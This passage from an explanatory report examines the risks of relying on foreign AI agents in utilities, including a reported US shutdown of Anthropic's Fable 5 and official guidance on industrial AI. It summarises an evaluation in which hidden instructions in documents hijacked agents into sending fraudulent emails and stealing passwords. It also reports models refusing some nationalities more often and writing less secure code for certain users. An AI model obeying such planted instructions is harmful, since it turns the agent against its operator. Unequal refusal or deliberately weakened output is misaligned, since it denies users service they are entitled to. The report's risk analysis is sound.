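However, steps are often not independent, and the formula can then be too pessimistic. Some tasks may be hard throughout, for example because a log file is in a dialect that the agent reads badly. Suppose the reliability per step is 99.5% in nine tasks out of ten and 89.5% in the tenth. The average is still 98.5%, but the agent completes about 83% of 20-step tasks instead of 74%, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer tasks.

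One mistake can also cause others. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that invented information from one component can spread to others that treat it as true. This increases the damage. It does not change the probability of a flawless run if *p* is the chance that a step succeeds when all the earlier ones have succeeded, because a run stops being flawless at its first mistake. An agent that misreads a service interval at step three may order the wrong parts, book the wrong technician and write a convincing report about both.

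To use the formula, researchers therefore need to measure reliability within complete tasks. Testing each step separately with correct inputs would miss problems that build up over a long task, such as an agent losing track of an earlier instruction. It would also miss mistakes that the agent later corrects.

### How governments and businesses responded to the June shutdown

Birchall (2026) reports in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* that the order came with little warning. The Next Web (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among the European users who lost access with no date for its return. It adds that Anthropic had still been negotiating with ENISA a few days earlier, so ENISA may have lost the prospect of using the model rather than an existing service.

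The British government asked the White House for an exemption and learned there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the shutdown raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. More chips would help British companies train or run other models but would not have restored access to Fable 5, because Anthropic keeps the model's parameters.

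Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports that the European Commission examined the consequences and insisted that such measures must not discriminate against partners. According to Newman (2026), in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk, and asked for cooperation on frontier AI. The Commission was thus asking the US for better treatment while emphasising Europe's technological independence.

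The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) focuses on independence. The council describes the shutdown as the arrival of a "kill switch", a way to turn off a service remotely. It wants public bodies to favour European suppliers, and European countries to reserve part of their computing power for frontier research. It also urges every organisation to keep an up-to-date assessment of its dependence on foreign providers.

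The council warns that running an American service in a French data centre would not remove the risk. The US government has authority over the company as well as its servers, so an American provider would have to obey an order to stop the service in Marseille too. A local data centre can still protect against a broken cable and, in the council's view, give France some leverage in negotiations.

In Poland, Forsal.pl's *Anthropic wyłącza swoje najlepsze modele AI po wydaniu zakazu przez rząd USA* compares losing the model to losing production software, since a company may have to stop work for its customers. According to naTemat, the security researcher Łukasz Olejnik wrote that Anthropic sells the service but Washington controls access to it. Anthropic told operators who had built Fable 5 into their own products to switch to its other models.

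### Warnings about Chinese and American suppliers

China's domestic and foreign intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, has warned people against using American models through unofficial marketplaces. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* lists the ministry's concerns as weak encryption, substituted models, stored data and possible back doors for espionage. The ministry has an interest in steering people towards Chinese products, but researchers have independently confirmed that some resellers substitute models, and any reseller can read the requests it forwards. These concerns are about resellers, so they are weak evidence against an American model that an operator buys directly.

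In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It gave agents ordinary tasks in simulated environments and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on the most secure of the three models, R1-0528, were on average about 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models used for comparison. Some hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords.

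The test involved agents but did not vary the user's nationality. A maintenance document with hidden instructions would put both an American and a Jordanian utility at risk. The result therefore supports caution about using R1-0528 in a plant, but it does not show that Chinese models treat foreigners worse. Booz Allen's finding that several newer Chinese models wrote less secure code for US government users addresses that question more directly.

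TechRadar reports that American companies still use Chinese models, mainly because they cost less. It names Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1, which companies can also run on their own machines.

The Pentagon has raised a similar concern about an American supplier. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then designated the company a supply chain risk and argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic denied that it could do this once Claude was running in the military's systems.

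Nationality was not the issue in that dispute, but a utility faces the same technical question of who can change or stop the model. A provider that runs the model can do both. If the utility runs a fixed copy, the provider can withhold updates but cannot change or stop that copy unless the utility has given it remote access.

### Why two suppliers under one government are not independent backups

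Having two suppliers protects an operator well against unrelated failures. If each supplier is out of service two days a year for its own technical reasons, and these outages are independent, both will be out on the same day only about once in 90 years.

A single government order could cut off both suppliers. If there is a 1% chance each year of an order that blocks both for 30 days, that adds an average of 0.3 days a year without either supplier, compared with about 0.01 days from technical failures. Nearly all the risk then comes from government orders, and adding a third American supplier would hardly reduce it because the same order could block that supplier too.

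The June order named only Anthropic's models, but in principle the US government could apply the same export classification to another American provider. it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban* traces the order's legal basis to that classification, which the US introduced in January 2025 as part of a general framework. Forsal.pl argues that American suppliers only appear to offer alternatives, since they all depend on decisions by the same administration.

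Either a second American supplier or Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 would have been a sufficient backup in June. A second supplier also protects against bankruptcy, a price increase or a closed account. This backup fails only when an order covers several companies or the customer's entire country.

Suppliers from different countries may also depend on the same model or cloud provider. A French model may run on an American company's cloud service, and two maintenance products with different names may both use Claude. An operator can identify these shared dependencies only by asking each supplier which model it uses and where that model runs.

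An operator can avoid depending on one government by using models from different countries, but those models may still make the same mistakes. In PowerBench, models from American and Chinese developers both refused Chinese users more often, and many models share weaknesses in African languages. A Kenyan hospital that bought one American and one Chinese model could get poor Swahili from both.

### Official guidance on industrial control systems

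CISA concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can produce plausible but false readings or explanations. It also recommends limiting active control by AI unless a person can intervene, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it.

CISA considers it safer to send data out of the plant for the AI to analyse than to give the AI permanent access to the plant's network. In Amman, the pumping station would send the agent a copy of its logs every hour. The agent could recommend a longer restart delay, and an engineer would review the change before entering it. A poor recommendation could still mislead her, but the agent could not change the pump's settings itself.

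The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Its guidance says that the operator, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person. This is sensible for safety, but it could produce unequal service if the agent is uncertain more often with Arabic files. An operator should therefore count these interruptions too.

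NIST is preparing more specific advice. The concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), emphasises predictable behaviour, safe failure and "graceful degradation", in which a system loses some functions without collapsing. In one example, a system degrades openly and alerts its supervisors, which is the opposite of silent degradation. The note does not discuss users' nationality.

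CISA's guidance is voluntary, and the ten kinds of risk in its overview don't include unequal performance for different nationalities. It does warn that foreign companies may have to follow their governments' instructions against a customer's interests. For a utility in Jordan, that warning applies to American suppliers too, although readers of the guidance, which was issued entirely by Western agencies, may think first of Chinese ones.

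### What operators can do, and what it costs

Before relying on an agent, operators should run an acceptance test with their own system prompt, account, file names and languages. If the utility in Amman tested only in clean English, it would learn little about how the agent handles Arabic comments in a control script. CISA recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then in the working plant.

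Such a test mainly requires staff time. If a realistic task takes two days to write, 40 tasks take 80 working days, although the utility can reuse them after every update. Even if the agent completes all 40, its true failure rate could be about 7%. Ten utilities that each contributed 40 tasks could lower that figure below 1%, if the tasks were relevant to all of them.

Operators can use contracts to reduce surprises from AI suppliers. CISA advises them to require details of the AI in a product, a warning if the supplier discovers that the AI can give improper advice, and the ability to turn AI features off. An operator worried about unequal treatment by nationality could require the supplier to disclose any rules that vary by country, any switching to weaker models, and any deliberate weakening of answers. It could also demand several months' notice before the supplier withdraws a model.

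A contract cannot require a supplier to disobey its government, and in June Anthropic had no advance notice to pass on to customers. A contract might still secure a refund or help with moving to another model. A small utility may be unable to negotiate these terms with a large provider, so it would do better to bargain through an association or buy from a local company willing to accept them.

Manual fallback works against all three failures if staff keep the skills for it. CISA recommends that systems be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and that staff learn to check AI results by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Practicing without the agent one day a month would take up about 5% of working days. The utility would also have to keep enough staff to run the plant without AI, which would reduce the savings that made the agent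 attractive.

A second model can take over after a cut-off and can also check the first model's work. Suppose 5% of the first agent's schedules are faulty. If the second model catches 80% of the faults, only 1% of the schedules remain faulty. If both models are weak in Arabic and the second catches only 20% of the faults, 4% of the schedules remain faulty. The operator must pay for both models, keep its tools compatible with them and repeat the acceptance tests for each, because an untested backup could fail when it is needed.

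Running an open-weight model locally gives the operator the most control over access, but the model keeps any tendency it learned in training to refuse requests or write insecure code. The operator must also handle security updates, which a small utility may do less well than a provider.

The hardware can be expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory. Nvidia's H200 AI processor has 141 gigabytes, so the utility would need eight of them. A server with eight typically costs several hundred thousand dollars, and a second one for emergencies would double that. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs only about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good desktop graphics card. This smaller model may be good enough for simple scheduling, and the acceptance test would show whether it is.

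Most utilities should prioritize manual procedures and a modest acceptance test, because these help whatever the cause of the failure. A large local model makes more sense for a national grid operator, or for several utilities that share it. CISA suggests asking, before any of these measures, whether an established technology would do the job. An ordinary scheduling program might plan the pump maintenance without any information about who is using it.

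### Are sovereignty concerns overstated?

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a country independently controls its AI technologies. They argue for it by analogy with air power. A country can buy good fighter aircraft abroad, but it still depends on its supplier, and if it uses another country's airfields, it can lose access to them. Similarly, a country that builds its services on foreign models relies on others for part of its power and could lose it.

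The French AI and Digital Council points to earlier cases outside AI. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the US imposed sanctions on him in 2025. The council also cites Adobe, which suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American presidential order. Adobe soon received a US licence to continue there, which shows that governments can soften such measures quickly.

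Skeptics of these concerns can point to the narrow scope of the June order. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few operators can have depended on it, and all of Anthropic's other models remained available. The council itself concedes that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring large productivity gains yet, and a waterworks, for example, could probably schedule its maintenance with last year's model. The council also considers long or large-scale cut-offs of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, unlikely.

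A utility that avoids foreign models to protect itself can end up worse off than if it had used one and temporarily lost access. Suppose a domestic model completes each step correctly 98.5% of the time and a foreign one 99.5%, and the utility orders 500 schedules of 20 steps over ten years. The domestic model would produce about 83 more faulty schedules. A month without the foreign model would affect about four schedules, which the engineers could write by hand.

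Average losses over ten years are a poor guide to the risk of relying on an agent for work that cannot wait. If a grid operator used one to respond to cyberattacks, a single night without it could matter more than years of slightly better performance. A cut-off is also more likely during a political conflict, when attacks on the grid may be more likely too.

Most countries cannot achieve complete independence. Clancy and Naugle describe the costs as enormous and list processors, electricity, water and skilled workers among the requirements. They also note that data centres have become military targets, citing Iranian drone attacks, so a national data centre replaces some political risk with physical risk. They propose measuring sovereignty as a share between 0 and 1, which allows for partial solutions. For example, Jordan could keep using American models for office work while its utilities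 shared a tested open-weight model for the few tasks that must continue during a dispute.
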